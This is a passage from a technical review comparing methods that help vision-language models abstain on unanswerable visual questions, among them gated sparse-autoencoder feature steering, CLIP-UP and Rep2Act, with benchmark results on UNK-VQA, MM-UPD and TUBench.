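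The researchers looked for features tied to abstaining on multiple-choice questions based on GQA, each with an "Unanswerable" option. They used 5,000 answerable questions and 20,000 unanswerable ones, the latter split equally among questions with the wrong image, an absent object, a false premise or a missing correct option. They kept only the questions the model handled correctly and compared which features were active when it abstained and when it answered. In one late layer, a single feature separated abstentions from answers with an AUROC of 99.8%.

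Steering strengthens the three features most closely tied to abstaining and weakens the three most closely tied to answering. If **h** is the activation, **a** the sum of the abstaining directions and **c** the sum of the answering ones, the new activation is

**h** + g · α · (**a** − **c**),

where α sets the strength and g is a gate between 0 and 1. The gate depends on how active the abstaining features already are, a quantity u:

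g = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(u − τ)/T)).

The threshold τ lies midway between the average u for abstentions and the average u for answers, and T is a quarter of the distance between those averages. An input with the average u for abstentions is 2T above the threshold and gets 88% of the full push, while one with the average u for answers gets 12%. The gate limits needless refusals, but it also makes steering weakest on questions where the missing evidence barely raises u.

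On UNK-VQA, steering raised LLaVA's abstention recall from 33.2% to 50.3% and lowered its accuracy on answerable questions from 37.5% to 31.5%. On 1,000 unanswerable and 1,000 answerable questions, steering would add 171 justified abstentions and lose 60 correct answers. The abstention prompt would add 606 and lose 314, which is considerably fewer justified abstentions gained per correct answer lost. Asking the model whether its own answer was correct, and rejecting answers it did not confirm, would add 153 and lose 71.

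Steering was therefore the most selective of these methods, but only slightly. The researchers' main score, the harmonic mean of the two rates, was 38.7% for steering and 37.3% for the self-check, with overlapping margins of error. Steering the raw activations without the autoencoder scored 38.2%, so the autoencoder added little. Steering randomly chosen features scored 35.6%, barely above the unsteered model's 35.2%, so the choice of features matters.

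Results on MM-UPD vary by the type of unanswerable question. The table gives dual accuracy, the benchmark's main score. The uncertainty column shows the best of six methods that reject an answer after the model has produced it.

| Method | Correct option missing | All options unsuitable | Image mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 24.6% | 37.2% | 53.4% |
| Steering | 30.2% | 45.5% | 57.6% |
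| Abstention prompt | 37.7% | 50.5% | 52.3% |
| Steering and prompt | 39.5% | 55.5% | 52.5% |
| Best uncertainty method | 41.3% | 49.4% | 54.9% |

Steering alone beat the abstention prompt only on mismatched images. Combining the two worked best for unsuitable options. For questions missing the right option, rejecting uncertain answers worked better than any use of steering. The researchers suggest that the features mainly capture a mismatch between image, question and options. When only the right option is missing, the question still suits the image, and the model has to work out its own answer and check each option against it.

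How they selected examples may also have contributed. They searched for abstaining features only among unanswerable questions that the model had already rejected correctly. If LLaVA rarely rejected questions with a missing option, few of those questions would have been in the search, and the features would mostly reflect the types of questions it already handled well.

Steering added only about 1% to response time in a small test. But it requires access to the model's activations and an autoencoder trained on them, so users of a closed commercial model can't apply it.

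### Adding a signal from CLIP

CLIP-UP, presented by Vardi, Nir and Shamir in 2026, gives a VLM outside information about whether the image and the question belong together. According to He and Chen, CLIP turns the image into one vector and the text into another, and CLIP-UP multiplies them entry by entry. If the image vector were (0.8, 0.6, 0.1) and the text vector (0.7, −0.5, 0.2), the product would be (0.56, −0.30, 0.02). The large positive first entry shows strong agreement, and the negative second entry shows disagreement. Adding the entries would give a single similarity score, but CLIP-UP keeps them separate so that it can learn which kinds of disagreement matter.

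A small trained component converts this product into a few extra vectors and places them before the prompt. These vectors don't correspond to any words, but they influence whether the VLM answers or abstains. The VLM's own parameters stay fixed during training, so a developer can restore its original behavior by removing the vectors.

Such a signal should be most useful when a question has nothing to do with the picture, and less useful for the distant billboard, where the question matches the photograph well and only the number is illegible. CLIP-UP did abstain there, but its whole reply was "I cannot answer." The method also has no equivalent for questions without images, whereas *Dr. No* could apply its method to a text-only task.

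### Other datasets and other kinds of doubt

He and Chen also used the 3B model to test several methods on UNK-VQA and TUBench, which covers code, geometry, tables and general visual questions. The table shows how often each method correctly chose whether to answer or abstain. The first two rows follow from the share of unanswerable questions in each dataset.

| Method | TUBench | UNK-VQA |
|---|---|---|
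| Always answer | 51.1% | 46.2% |
| Always abstain | 48.9% | 53.8% |
| Original model | 53.3% | 50.6% |
| CLIP-UP | 55.4% | 51.2% |
| LVLM-LP | 53.3% | 54.7% |
| Rep2Act | 56.8% | 55.4% |

Rep2Act did best on both, but it gained only 3.6 and 4.7 points over the original model, compared with almost 30 on VAD-R. On UNK-VQA, it scored less than two points higher than refusing every question would. He and Chen say the method generalises effectively, which is hard to reconcile with these figures.

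The stronger evidence for Rep2Act comes from TUBench's official prompts, under which its average F1 for abstaining rose from 29.6% to 53.3%, slightly above GPT-4o's 52.2%. The gain was very uneven. On questions about tables, F1 rose from 19.0% to 62.2%, but a classifier given only the image can get the answer to these questions from the blanked-out cells. On general visual questions, F1 fell slightly, from 69.1% to 68.6%, and accuracy fell from 71.4% to 68.2%.

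The transfer may be weak partly because the model learned when to choose A or U from only 1,226 VAD-R questions. Rep2Act's training also included 3,406 examples from two other datasets, among them unanswerable questions about photographs taken by blind people. But He and Chen excluded the A and U tokens of these examples from training to preserve the model's general abilities.

The paired data of Chandu and colleagues transferred better, raising Qwen-VL-Chat's accuracy on UNK-VQA by 19 points. The two datasets are fairly similar, since both draw on VQAv2 and include photographs with objects removed. Qwen-VL-Chat gained only 1.6 points on VizWiz, which contains questions that blind people asked about their own, often poorly taken, photographs. LLaVA gained 2.5 points there from adding the paired data to its ordinary training. VizWiz also contains many answerable questions, so these small gains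 could hide a larger improvement in abstention. Still, of these results, they are the closest to what a user would experience.

The features in *Dr. No* came from GQA and transferred to UNK-VQA and MM-UPD, where they also helped. However, *Dr. No* chose the layer and strength separately for each benchmark, using questions similar to the benchmark's own. It used a later layer and a strength of 5 for UNK-VQA, and an earlier layer and a strength of 2 for MM-UPD. Someone with a new kind of question would need to collect examples of it to know which layer and strength to use.

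The ranking of methods also changed with the model. On Qwen3.5-2B, steering raised dual accuracy for mismatched images from 31.2% to 50.7%, but an uncertainty method reached 55.9%. In text-only tests, features found in unanswerable mathematics problems helped with other mathematics problems, raising the harmonic mean from 71.1% to 77.6%, but not with questions that require combining facts from several passages. The researchers conclude that no signal for abstaining is universal, which is consistent with the uneven performance of probes across types of missing evidence.

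Disputed galaxies are harder for all these methods. Steering and decision tokens make a model act on uncertainty already present in the model, but the models' captions had shown no sign of uncertainty. Training could supply the missing knowledge only if the examples taught the model to tell a clear spiral from a doubtful one, which would require labeled galaxies, not just more pairs of everyday photographs.
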